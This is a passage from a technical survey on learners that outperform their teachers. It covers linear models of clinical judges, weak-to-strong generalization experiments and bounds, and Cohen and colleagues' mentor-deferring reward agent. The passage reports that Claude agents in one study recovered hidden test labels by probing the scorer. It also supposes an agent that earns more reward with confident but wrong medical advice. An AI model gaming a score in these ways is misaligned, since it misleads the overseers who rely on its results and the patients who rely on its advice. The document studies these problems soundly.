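Rₑ measures how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the truth, and G measures how closely the judge's formula agrees with that sum. Rₛ measures how well the formula predicts the judge's actual ratings. C is the correlation between the formula's errors in predicting the ratings and the best weighted sum's errors in predicting the truth. C is positive if the judge notices something valid that no weighted sum can express.

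The filter removes both inconsistency and valid insight because it can't separate them. For the average psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was about 0.77 and C was 0.08. Removing inconsistency therefore raised the correlation by about 0.07, and discarding valid insight lowered it by a little under 0.05.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists gave a correlation of 0.35, better than the typical formula. A formula fitted to these averages did slightly worse, at 0.33, since averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. The pooled judgement was more accurate than the typical psychologist but less accurate than the best one, who reached 0.39. Goldberg quotes a warning by Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share misconceptions about the evidence, a formula that simulates them will also weight it badly.

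The advantage also appears outside psychiatry. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combines results from 259 judgement tasks, mostly laboratory experiments. (The published version, from 2008, covers 249.) On average, the judges' judgements had a correlation of 0.55 with the truth, and their formulas' had 0.64. The formulas helped most when the judges had little expertise and no opportunity to learn the task.

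The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the 0.64 from formulas fitted to the same judgements, and they note that only a test on new cases can establish a formula's accuracy. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* also faults earlier reviews of this kind for not correcting for measurement error and other flaws in the original studies.

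Goldberg's explanation for why the formulas work is that each one captures the judge's own strategy and applies it consistently. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, challenged this explanation by comparing the formulas with others whose weights were random in size. The researchers chose only the sign of each weight, so that a higher test score, for example, always counted in a student's favour. The table gives average correlations with the truth in five studies.

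| What the judges predicted | Judge | Formula imitating the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Student grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
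| Values of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights, and equal weights did better in every study. Dawes had made the same case for random weights with the right signs in a talk, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*. The exact weights matter little because different weighted sums of the same facts tend to give similar results. If X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.8.

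Consistency is still part of the explanation, since a random formula is as consistent as any other. But these results give little reason to think that the imitating formulas had extracted a better strategy from the judges. According to Dawes, experts are good at picking out which facts matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them.

The form of the copy also matters. Dawes knew of one published case in which the copies did worse than the people they imitated. In it, 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time, and formulas modelled on them were right 72% of the time. Goldberg then rescaled some financial ratios that had very uneven distributions and reanalysed the data. This time, 72% of the formulas beat the officers they imitated. The officers' judgements were the same in both analyses, but weighted sums of the original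 ratios had described them poorly.

Dawes also describes a case in which copying the expert would probably have achieved nothing. Doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded a set of features, and rated how severe each case was. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. The features the doctors recorded did predict survival, but only after a researcher weighted them to fit the survival times.

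## Can a learner with better background knowledge outperform the teacher who labels its data?

Goldberg's formulas got all their information about mental illness from the psychologists' ratings. A large language model, by contrast, is trained on a vast amount of text before it learns a new task, and some of that text was written by people who do the task better than its teacher. If the teacher's labels only have to show the model which task to do, many of them can be wrong without hurting its performance much.

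Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this idea at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, to learn how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small model, the *teacher*, stood in for the human operator, and a large one, the *student*, for the more capable system. The teacher trained on correct answers for a task and then labeled new examples, with some mistakes. The student had general pretraining, but for this task it trained only on the teacher's labels. A second copy of the large model trained on correct answers instead, and its score served as a ceiling.

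The researchers then test all three against the truth and calculate the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score).

A PGR (performance gap recovered) of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as if every label had been correct. In one experiment the teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which classified 56.6% of the test images correctly. The student scored 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones. It therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 percentage points between AlexNet's score and its own best score, a PGR of about 0.42.

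### Results by task

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. On the language datasets, the models classified answers or statements as correct or incorrect. In reward modelling, they predicted which of two chatbot replies a person preferred.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Most successful remedy |
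|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | Confidence loss: from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap between teacher and student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, above 40% for some small gaps | Intermediate teachers: clear gains, especially for larger students |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the replies: a gain of 10 to 20 points |

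The *confidence loss* trains the student on a weighted average of the teacher's label and the student's own current answer, with the student's answer rounded to yes or no. For the largest students, the weight on their own answer eventually reaches 0.75. At that weight, if the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student leans towards "yes", the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. For chess, the remedy was to have each model teach a slightly larger one, instead of having the smallest teach the largest directly.

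Outperforming the teacher doesn't prove that the teaching helped. In chess, some students with very weak teachers did worse than the same model with no training on puzzles. The only chess games in their pretraining data were by players rated 1800 or higher, so the data already contained better play than their teachers could provide.

### Why the student doesn't learn every mistake

Training rewards the student for reproducing the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones. But with limited data, the student learns the patterns that are easiest for it to express. Pretraining has given it a *representation*, a list of numbers computed from each input, and a simple rule applied to those numbers may separate right answers from wrong ones. The teacher's mistakes come from the teacher's limitations, and there may be no simple rule that reproduces them from the student's representation.

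Burns and colleagues checked this by changing the kind of error while keeping the labels equally accurate. In a test on science questions, the student was a simple classifier using all the features of a fixed representation. When the teacher was the same kind of classifier with only some of those features, the student could reproduce all the teacher's mistakes and gained little. When they flipped correct labels at random instead, the student became much more accurate than its labels. They also tried adding random flips to the labels of a limited teacher. The student recovered roughly that teacher's original accuracy, so it had removed the random errors but kept the teacher's own errors, which it could reproduce.

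This resembles filtering out an operator's scattered errors, except that a student with a good representation can pool single answers to many related questions instead of needing many answers to the same one.

### A bound on the student's error

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) turned this explanation into a theorem in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Their models predict a number for each input. A model's error is the average squared difference between its predictions and the true values, and the *disagreement* between student and teacher is the average squared difference between their predictions.

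The theorem assumes that the student has a class of functions to choose from and finds the one closest to the teacher's. The class must be *convex*, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the class is also in the class. This holds if the student keeps its pretrained representation fixed and trains only a final linear layer. Lastly, the true function must be in the class. Under these assumptions,

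student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement.

If the teacher's error is 0.25 and the disagreement is 0.09, the student's error is at most 0.16.

In the geometric proof, each function is a point, and the distance between two functions is the square root of their average squared difference. The functions the student can represent form a convex region that contains the true function. The teacher lies outside this region, 0.5 from the true function. Training moves the student to the point in the region nearest the teacher, which is 0.3 from the teacher.

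Now draw a line from the student to the truth. Because the region is convex, the whole line lies inside it. If this line made an angle of less than 90° with the line from the student to the teacher, a small step towards the truth would also bring the student closer to the teacher. That is impossible, because the student is already at the nearest point. The angle is therefore at least 90°, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

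0.5² ≥ 0.3² + (distance from student to truth)².

The student is at most 0.4 from the truth, so its error is at most 0.16. With an unrestricted linear final layer, the angle is exactly 90°, so the student's error is exactly 0.16. In that case, the student inherits 0.16 of the teacher's 0.25 error and avoids the remaining 0.09 because it can't express that part.

The theorem makes no assumption about the teacher's errors, but the size of the student's gain depends on them. If the student's class also contains the teacher's function, the nearest point is that function, so the disagreement is zero and the student's error stays at 0.25. The student therefore gains most when its class includes the true function but can't reproduce the teacher's mistakes.

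The disagreement between student and teacher is useful because anyone can measure it without knowing the truth. But it is evidence of a gain only if the truth is in the student's class, or close to it. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an example in which two possible truths fit the same inputs, teacher's labels and trained student, so the disagreement is 1 in both cases. The student does worse than the teacher under one truth (an error of 4.25 against 3.25) and better under the other (8.25 against 11.25). No amount of unlabelled data can show which case applies.

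Charikar and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a class that contains only an approximation of the true function. If the best function in the class has an error of ε, the bound on the student's error grows by a term of order √ε. With ε = 0.01, that term is of order 0.1, which could cancel the gain of 0.09 in the example. Training on a finite number of labels adds further terms, and halving them takes 16 times as much data.

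These corrections matter in practice. Charikar and colleagues used eight teachers to train a model to predict how readily molecules dissolve in fat. The student's error always exceeded the teacher's error minus the disagreement between the two, by 0.04 to 0.17. Even so, the teacher with the smallest error minus disagreement produced the best student.

Later work relaxes the other assumptions. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification with cross-entropy. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) relates the student's average gain over the teacher to their average disagreement, without requiring a convex class. It finds that a student is more likely to outperform its teacher if it approximates the average of the teachers that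 different training runs might have produced.

### Too much training removes the gain

A student that could learn its teacher's mistakes may still avoid them if training stops early enough. Burns and colleagues expect that, with unlimited data, ordinary training would make a student imitate its teacher perfectly and so do no better than the teacher (a PGR of zero). Their reward-modelling students showed signs of this. When the gap between teacher and student was wide, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data.

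Stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks. But finding that moment requires correct answers. When the researchers instead used agreement with the teacher's labels to decide when to stop, they got only about 5 of those 15 points. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes from theory that the teacher has to be reasonably good and that the student shouldn't train on its labels for too long.

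In experiments by Burns and colleagues, larger students reproduced fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn those mistakes. Whether a student copies a mistake seems to depend more on how easily it can express the mistake than on whether it can express it at all.

### Newer models and methods

A student can also benefit from a teacher that knows different things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student with 60% accuracy could reach 75% by training on labels from a teacher with only 70%. It proposes that the two have complementary knowledge, and studies this with 12 pairs of open models on 15 language tasks. *SwS* (2025) describes a similar case in mathematics, where a student improved after reinforcement learning on answers from a generally weaker teacher. The researchers had first removed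 problems on which the two consistently disagreed.

General improvements to the method have been harder to find. EleutherAI, an open research group, tried several modifications, and only a version of the confidence loss showed possible signs of helping consistently.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning four earlier methods for predicting which chatbot reply people prefer, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, which reached 0.97 in five days.

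That figure may be too high, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some agents worked out correct test labels by changing one answer and checking whether the score rose. The best method also worked on new mathematics and coding datasets, which is better evidence than that figure. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on code, where the student's guesses before training were much worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much more capable student, the gain was half a point, which is within noise. They attribute this to the weak signal from the student's own preferences, and suspect that a better way of eliciting them would help.

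Both disappointing results involved methods that use the student's own judgement to correct the teacher's labels. Such methods can't help much where the student's judgement is poor or where it shares the teacher's weaknesses. Shared weaknesses may be common within a model family. *CritICL* (2026) compares Qwen models with 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters and finds that they share 7 of their 10 most frequent kinds of failure.

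Another approach is to be selective about the teacher's labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses several teachers and starts with the examples they all agree on. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a model's internal activations to learn which labels to trust, because confident mistakes can do severe damage when the data differ from what the teacher trained on.

### Weak models as stand-ins for people

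The main objection to these experiments, which Burns and colleagues raise themselves, is that a small model may be a poor substitute for a human operator. Their student models were not particularly likely to have learned the errors a small language model makes. But a model trained to predict human text, including its mistakes, may be able to reproduce a human teacher's misconceptions as easily as the truth.

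In an extreme test, the teacher's answer was added to the end of every question, so the student could imitate the teacher by copying it. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046, with an uncertainty of 0.108, although a few tasks still showed real gains. These near-zero averages match what the geometry predicts when the student's function class contains the teacher's function.

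A student might pick up its teacher's bad intentions in the same way it picks up mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) warns that a deliberately misaligned teacher could produce a misaligned student, but does not test this.

Larger students copied fewer mistakes, so the problem might shrink as models improve. However, pretraining did not specifically prepare these students to imitate their teachers, so the trend may not hold for human teachers. A better reason for optimism is that only some human errors are predictable. A student should be able to discard slips due to tiredness or carelessness, much as it discarded the random flips. This reasoning doesn't apply to widely shared misconceptions, which appear throughout the text the student has read.

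The students may also have seen people do these tasks well during pretraining. A system with abilities beyond any human's could not have learned them from such examples, so its knowledge might be harder to draw out. The image experiment partly addresses this concern because its student had learned from pictures without labels. But people are good at recognizing objects, so the experiment doesn't show whether a teacher could draw out an ability that no person has.

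Burns and colleagues suggest checking the comparison directly by having third-grade schoolchildren supervise the strongest models, which they leave to future work.

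## How can an agent that seeks reward be guaranteed to match its operator?

Unlike a student that learns only from its teacher's labels, an agent that receives rewards can see how well an action turned out, so it doesn't have to guess which of its operator's habits are mistakes. This makes it possible to guarantee that the agent will match its operator, whatever kind of errors the operator makes.

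The central theorem comes from Cohen and colleagues, who call their agent Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. "Boxed" refers to the sealed room that holds the computer and the reward-giver. The box is part of a separate safety argument, and the theorems below don't depend on it. "Myopic" means the agent pursues only the reward of the current *episode*, a stretch of *m* steps. The operator is the person their paper calls the mentor.

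### How the agent decides

The agent keeps a probability for every world-model on one list and for every possible operator policy on another. At the start of each episode, it takes the most probable world-model and works out the plan that would earn the most reward in the episode if that model were true. It then decides at random whether to carry out this plan or hand the whole episode to the operator. The probability of deferral is

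min(1, η × expected information gain),

where η is a positive constant chosen by the designer.

*Expected information gain* measures how much the agent expects its beliefs to change if the operator plays the episode. For each way the episode could go, the agent computes the new probability it would assign to each pair of a world-model and an operator policy. It measures the change as the average of log₂(new probability/old probability) over all pairs, weighted by the new probabilities. It then averages this over all the ways the episode could go, weighted by how likely it currently thinks each one is. The agent updates its beliefs about the world after every episode, but updates its beliefs about the operator only after episodes the operator played.

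In a version of the coin game with one move per episode, the agent knows that tails gives a reward of 1/2. It thinks heads is equally likely to give 1 or 0, and that the operator is equally likely to flip a fair coin or always play tails. In fact, heads gives 1 and the operator flips a coin. The two world-models tie, and if the agent always breaks the tie in favour of the false one, where heads gives 0, it plans to play tails.

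The agent gives a probability of 1/4 to the operator playing heads, which would settle both questions and provide 2 bits of information. If the operator played tails, the agent would learn nothing about heads and would become only slightly more confident that the operator always plays tails, a gain of 0.08 bits. The expected gain is 1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × 0.08 = 0.56 bits, so with η = 1/2 the agent defers with probability 0.28. After seeing the operator play heads once, the agent has nothing left to learn, so it never defers again and plays heads from then on.

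### Why deferral dies out

Theorem 1, "Limited Exploration", states that the expected sum of the squared deferral probabilities over all episodes is finite. The deferral probability therefore approaches zero with probability 1. If it stayed above 0.1, for instance, each episode would add at least 0.01 to the sum, making it infinite.

The proof compares what the agent expects to learn with how much there is to learn. Write *p* for the deferral probability and IG for the expected information gain from watching the operator. An agent that defers with probability *p* expects to gain at least *p* × IG from the episode, since it may also learn something when it acts for itself. The deferral rule ensures that *p* is at most η × IG, and multiplying both sides by *p* gives

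p² ≤ η × p × IG ≤ η × (expected gain from the episode).

The *entropy* H of the prior, which is roughly the average number of bits needed to identify the right hypothesis, limits the total information gain. When H is finite, the information gained equals H minus the entropy that remains (*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, 2021). The remaining entropy can't be negative, so the gains from all episodes add up to at most H. The squares of *p* therefore add up to at most ηH on average.

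But this is an average over every world and operator the agent considers, weighted by their prior probabilities. The theorem has to hold in the real world with the real operator. Let w₁ be the prior probability of the true world-model and w₂ that of the operator's true policy. The real pair contributes one term to the average, with weight w₁w₂, and since no term is negative, this one can't exceed the whole. Dividing by its weight gives the bound that Cohen and colleagues derive in their appendix:

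expected sum of p² ≤ ηH/(w₁w₂).

In the coin game, H is 2 bits and η, w₁ and w₂ are all 1/2, so the bound is 4, while the true expected sum is about 0.47. With a bound of 4, the deferral probability can be 0.1 or more in at most 400 episodes on average, and 0.01 or more in at most 40,000.

Dividing by w₁w₂ is harmless with four hypotheses, but not with a realistic list. Suppose each extra bit in a hypothesis's description halves its prior probability, and the true world-model and the operator's policy each take 100 bits to describe. Then 1/(w₁w₂) is 2²⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, and a real person's policy would take far more than 100 bits to describe.

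### How fast deferral falls

In their original paper, Cohen and colleagues remark that Theorem 1 "essentially means" that the deferral probability falls faster than 1/√i, where i is the episode number. In the extended version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), they say this about the expected value of the probability instead.

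Neither version follows from a finite sum of squares. Suppose an agent defers only in episodes 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, with probability 1/k in episode 2ᵏ. The squares of these probabilities add up to about 1.64. But in episode i = 2²⁰, roughly the millionth, the deferral probability is 1/20, which is about 50 times 1/√i.

The deferral probability can rise, because evidence against a favoured hypothesis can leave the agent less certain, with more to learn. The extended version itself describes the decline in this probability as non-uniform. The remark would be right if the probability never rose.

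If the expected sum of squares is at most S, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the agent defers to the operator in at most √(SN) of the first N episodes on average. With S = 4 and a million episodes, that is at most 2,000 deferrals, or 0.2%. This share approaches zero as N grows, but the agent may still defer infinitely often, since √(SN) has no upper limit.

### From accurate predictions to matching

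Theorem 2 concerns the agent's beliefs about what follows from the operator's actions, not about which actions the operator will take. Suppose the operator plays the next episode. The agent's most probable world-model and the true world-model each give a probability to every way the episode could go, given the operator's true policy. The theorem states that the largest difference between the two models' probabilities approaches zero with probability 1.

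The idea behind the proof is that a wrong prediction would give the agent something to learn, and so a reason to defer. Suppose the two models disagree by at least ε about the probability of some sequence of events, so that at least one of them gives that sequence a probability of ε or more. The agent takes both models seriously. If the posterior probability of the truth never falls below some number z, then the agent gives the sequence a probability of at least zε. If the sequence occurred, the odds between the two models would shift by a factor of at least 1/(1 − ε). Cohen and colleagues calculate that the expected information gain is then at least

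½z³ε(1 − √(1 − ε))².

The deferral probability therefore stays above a fixed positive number as long as the error is at least ε. Theorem 1 rules this out in the long run.

This argument works only if z is greater than zero. The expected value of 1/p*, where p* is the posterior probability of the true pair of hypotheses, never increases from one episode to the next. A positive quantity with this property converges to a finite value with probability 1, so p* can't fall to zero. In the coin game, p* starts at 1/4, and the chance that it ever drops below 1/400 is at most 1%.

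The agent can't calculate z, however, because it doesn't know which hypothesis is true. A low deferral probability therefore doesn't show that the agent's predictions are accurate. With z = 1/4, ε = 0.1 and η = 1/2, the proof guarantees only that the deferral probability is at least about one in a million, so an agent could be wrong by ten percentage points about what would happen under the operator and still almost never defer.

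By Theorem 3, the agent's predictions of what will happen when it follows its own plan also become accurate. This relies on a result from *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (Hutter, 2009) about a predictor that always uses the most probable model from a countable list. If the true model is on the list, the predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

To apply this to an agent that acts, Cohen and colleagues imagine an outside observer who knows how the agent chooses its actions and predicts its whole history. The observer's most probable model always matches the agent's, so the observer's predictions converge. These predictions cover a mixture of the agent's plan and the operator's actions. Once the deferral probability is below 1/2, the plan makes up more than half of that mixture, so the error in predicting the plan is at most twice the error in predicting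 the mixture.

A predictor that uses only its most probable model has a much weaker worst-case guarantee than one that averages over all its models, weighted by their probabilities. Hutter's bound on the total prediction error of the single-model predictor is 21h/w, where w is the prior probability of the truth and h is the number of steps the predictor looks ahead. The bound for the averaging predictor is h × ln(1/w). If w is one in a million, the first bound is 21 million times h and the second is about 14 times h. Cohen and colleagues accept the weaker guarantee because their safety argument concerns the contents of the single model that the agent plans with.

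Theorem 4 is the matching guarantee: in the limit, the agent's value is no lower than the operator's. Value now means expected total reward over the episode. With accurate predictions under both policies, the argument is a chain:

true value of the plan ≈ predicted value of the plan ≥ predicted value of the operator's policy ≈ true value of the operator's policy.

The first link comes from Theorem 3 and the last from Theorem 2. The middle link holds because the agent chooses the plan with the highest predicted value, and the operator's policy is one of the options. This is true even if the agent doesn't know what the operator's policy is.

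Suppose the model predicts a total reward of 6.8 for both the plan and the operator, and each prediction is within 0.1 of the truth. The plan then earns at least 6.7 and the operator at most 6.9, so the agent falls short by at most 0.2. The largest possible shortfall shrinks as the errors shrink. In episodes that the operator plays, the shortfall is zero.

### Why the guarantee is not "higher"

No agent can do better than an operator who already acts perfectly, so no theorem can guarantee that an agent will surpass every operator. The agent can also fail to surpass an operator who acts badly. Suppose that in the coin game heads pays 1 and tails pays 1/2, but the operator always plays tails. The agent gives probability 0.6 to heads paying 0 and 0.4 to heads paying 1. It plans with the more probable model, so it plays tails, and when it defers, the operator plays tails too. The agent soon becomes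 confident about what the operator will do and eventually stops deferring. All four theorems hold in this example, yet both players earn 1/2 forever because neither tries heads.

The agent's predictions have to become accurate only for what it and the operator do, and can stay wrong about everything else. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes a theorem that a designer can build a prior whose bias an acting agent never overcomes, even though the prior gives every hypothesis some probability. A learner that only watches can overcome any such bias with enough data, because its beliefs don't affect what it sees. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites a related result by Leike and Hutter that an agent that maximizes expected reward over all its models may never find the best policy if it expects exploring to lose too much reward.

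When the operator flips a coin, the same argument guarantees that the agent will surpass the operator. The operator plays heads half the time, so by Theorem 2 the agent's model must eventually predict the payoff of heads correctly. The agent then plays heads and earns 1, compared with the operator's 0.75.

This extends to longer episodes of m actions. If the operator would take each of a plan's actions with probability at least c in the same situation, then every action sequence in the plan has probability at least cᵐ under the operator. An error of ε in predicting the operator's episodes therefore becomes an error of at most ε/cᵐ in predicting the plan's results. This bound still approaches zero as ε does, so the agent eventually does at least as well as the best plan of this kind.

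An agent can therefore learn enough to surpass an operator who hesitates between good and bad moves, but it may not if the operator never makes the good move. The factor 1/cᵐ, which is ten billion when c = 0.1 and the plan has ten steps, also makes long plans much harder to learn this way. Cohen and colleagues expect their agent to do far better than match the operator, but they don't derive that from Theorem 4.

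### What happens when an assumption fails

The agent can do worse than its operator if its prior excludes the true world-model. Suppose tails always pays 0.3, and heads pays 1 in 40% of episodes and 0 in the rest. The operator always plays heads and averages 0.4. The agent considers only two world-models, in which heads pays off 90% or 10% of the time. The 10% model fits the results better, so the agent's probability for it approaches 1. The agent then plays tails, since it expects only 0.1 from heads. Because it is nearly certain of its model, it also stops deferring to the operator, and it earns 0.1 less per episode than the operator would, forever.

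Hutter warns that a most-probable-model predictor can still be run when the truth is not on its list of models, but that this does not mean it will work well. The truth essentially has to be close to one of the models. It must also be close enough for that model to rank the agent's options correctly. A model with a payoff rate of 35% would also have been wrong, but it would have led the agent to play heads.

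*Finite entropy.* Suppose the operator reads out an unknown whole number n, one binary digit per episode, and the agent's prior for n is proportional to 1/(n(log n)²), starting from n = 2. These probabilities can be scaled to add up to 1, but their entropy is infinite. The reading always ends because each number has finitely many digits. But the agent's expected information gain over all episodes is infinite, and so is the bound in Theorem 1. Deferral might still die out, but the proof no longer establishes that it does.

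Cohen and colleagues prove that their prior over world-models has finite entropy. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the same requirement for agents that seek information for its own sake. Unless such an agent discounts future information, its prior needs finite entropy, because otherwise the total information it tries to maximize may be infinite.

The theorems assume that the operator's policy depends only on the history the agent has also seen. Suppose instead that a card visible only to the operator shows which side will give a reward of 1 in this episode, while the other side gives 0. The operator always picks the right side and gets 1. The agent can't see the card, so the best it can do alone is 1/2 on average.

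In the agent's world-models, rewards depend on the history and the action, not on who chose the action. If the same action succeeds for the operator but fails for the agent, none of these models can represent both outcomes, and the matching guarantee is lost. The operator can still change over time, as long as the changes depend on the shared history. Improving by studying the record of past episodes causes no difficulty, but improving by reading a book at home might, because the book is not part of that history.

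All four theorems are about reward, so they apply to performance on the task only if the reward measures it. Suppose a reward-giver scores medical advice partly by how confident it sounds. The operator gives correct advice, admits some doubts, and gets 0.7. If the agent learns that confident but wrong advice gets 0.9, and gives that advice, it surpasses the operator in reward while doing the job worse.

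Cohen and colleagues accept that an agent asked for a solution has an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only as far as the reward-giver can tell the difference. They suggest that after a convincing proposal turns out to be faulty, a team should ask for a new proposal in one episode and the best argument against it in the next. The reward-givers might then become better judges over time. They do not prove a theorem to support this informal suggestion.

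The proofs require an operator who is available forever, because the probability that the agent defers approaches zero but may never reach it. If the coin-flipping operator plays tails in the first ten deferred episodes and then leaves, the agent keeps playing tails and earns 0.5, while the operator would have averaged 0.75.

Cohen and colleagues point out that many copies of the agent could share one operator. They also suggest dismissing the operator once the agent performs well enough, which they say sacrifices any guarantee of continued improvement. Dismissal also means that if the agent later meets a new kind of situation, Theorem 2 no longer ensures that it learns how the operator would have done there.

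The guarantee assumes *unlimited computation*. Prior support requires an enormous list of hypotheses, so the agent has to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. It then has to find the best plan. With 10 possible actions and 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ action sequences, even before counting plans that react to events. An agent that checked a billion of them would see one in 100 billion. Even with a perfect world-model, it could miss every plan as good as the operator's policy, and the middle link of the chain would fail.

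That link holds for any plan that scores at least as high under the model as the operator's policy, even if it isn't the best plan. An agent that could predict the operator well could therefore keep the link with a limited search by adding the operator's predicted policy to its list of options. There is no such shortcut for the list of world-models. Cohen and colleagues call their agent "wildly intractable" and compare it to minimax, the exhaustive search method that preceded practical chess and Go programs.

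### Why there is no deadline

Theorem 4 gives no bound on when the agent will fall noticeably short of the operator for the last time, and no theorem this general could. Hutter shows why with a two-model example. One model predicts ones forever, and the other, which is true, predicts n ones followed by zeros. Nothing before the change distinguishes the models, and n can be arbitrarily large. A predictor that favours the first model will be wrong at the change, so any fixed deadline fails for some n.

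The number of bad episodes can also be a problem. In the coin game, each time the coin-flipping operator plays tails, the agent becomes more confident that the operator always plays tails. It then expects to learn less from deferring, so it waits longer before deferring again. It waits about 360 episodes on average after ten tails in a row, and nearly 200,000 after twenty.

A run of k tails has probability 1/2ᵏ, and for large k the wait after it is about 2ᵏ × 4/(k + 1.4) episodes. The product of the two is 4/(k + 1.4), and the sum of these terms over all k is infinite. The expected number of episodes before the agent sees the operator play heads is therefore infinite, even though it will see this eventually with probability 1. Until then, the agent's own plan earns 1/2, while the operator averages 0.75. This happens even with only four hypotheses, one of which is true.

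A list of all computable hypotheses adds another source of delay. Ebtekar and Cohen recall Cohen and Hutter's observation that, in this case, an agent's confidence in a statement about the entire future, such as "all future rewards will be non-negative", can grow more slowly than any computable function.

Ebtekar and Cohen get a finite-time bound for an agent with one or more mentors by changing how the agent decides to defer. They replace the information-gain rule with a fixed schedule, under which the agent hands over at step *t* with probability t^(−1/3) unless a mentor is already in control. The mentor then acts for about ln(t)/(6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor. The agent also hands over when its predicted value gets too low. It plans with a weighted average of all its world-models instead of the most probable one. They prove that the number of the first T steps at which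 the agent is noticeably worse than its best mentor grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε), for any positive ε. They note that the earlier pessimistic agent of Cohen and Hutter had a guarantee only in the limit.

The bound depends on the true world-model's prior probability, w, only through ln(1/w). If w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, ln(1/w) is about 69, whereas 1/w is about 10³⁰. But the method requires the mentor to act often. With γ = 0.9, the schedule alone has the mentor act nearly a fifth of the time around the millionth step, even if the agent has nothing left to learn.

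The bound also takes a long time to become useful. It limits the sum of the squared shortfalls, each at most 1, so it rules nothing out until it is smaller than the number of steps. With a single mentor, γ = 0.9, the same prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and an agent that considers rewards as low as −2 possible, the bound exceeds the number of steps for roughly the first 95 billion steps.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) studies an agent that starts with no prior knowledge. The goal is for the agent's performance to approach the mentor's while the number of requests for help grows more slowly than the number of steps. The paper measures regret against the mentor over a whole run from the same starting state, so early losses count. The agent has to judge how similar its present state is to states it has already seen, instead of using a prior over worlds.

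## What do perfect recall and coherent beliefs add?

The expectation that a reward-seeking agent will go far beyond its operator rests on the agent making fuller use of the same evidence. The agent remembers all of their shared history, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and picks the action it then expects to earn the most reward. People forget things, misjudge evidence and act out of habit.

Cohen and colleagues offer this only as a conjecture. Cohen and Hutter make a similar conjecture about their pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by the lowest value that any of its most probable world-models predicts. At a setting of 99%, those models together cover just over 99% of the agent's belief. Cohen and Hutter hesitantly suggest that people "very often" fail to notice and exploit patterns that, given what they have seen, are 99% likely to be real. They expect the agent to exploit such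 patterns.

They say this only roughly predicts what the agent would do, and it can fail. Suppose 200 world-models contain a pattern and share 99.5% of the probability equally, so that each has a little under 0.5%. A rival model without the pattern has the remaining 0.5%, which makes it the most probable individual model. The agent therefore keeps it and continues to plan for the possibility that the pattern is a coincidence.

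Cohen and Hutter also argue that an agent without this pessimism is close to optimal by definition, while people don't seem to act optimally. But "optimal" here means optimal by the agent's own beliefs, which may be wrong. Neither paper tests its conjecture on people.

### Remembering everything

The game theorist Harold Kuhn defined *perfect recall* in 1953. A player has it if, at every decision, they still know everything they knew at earlier decisions and every action they took. The agents of Cohen and his co-authors have perfect recall because their policies take the whole history as input.

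Two theorems explain why a better memory should not hurt. The statistician I. J. Good (1967) considered someone who can look at a free piece of evidence before choosing an action. If they look, they update by Bayes' rule and take the action with the highest expected value. Good proved that looking first never lowers the value they should expect:

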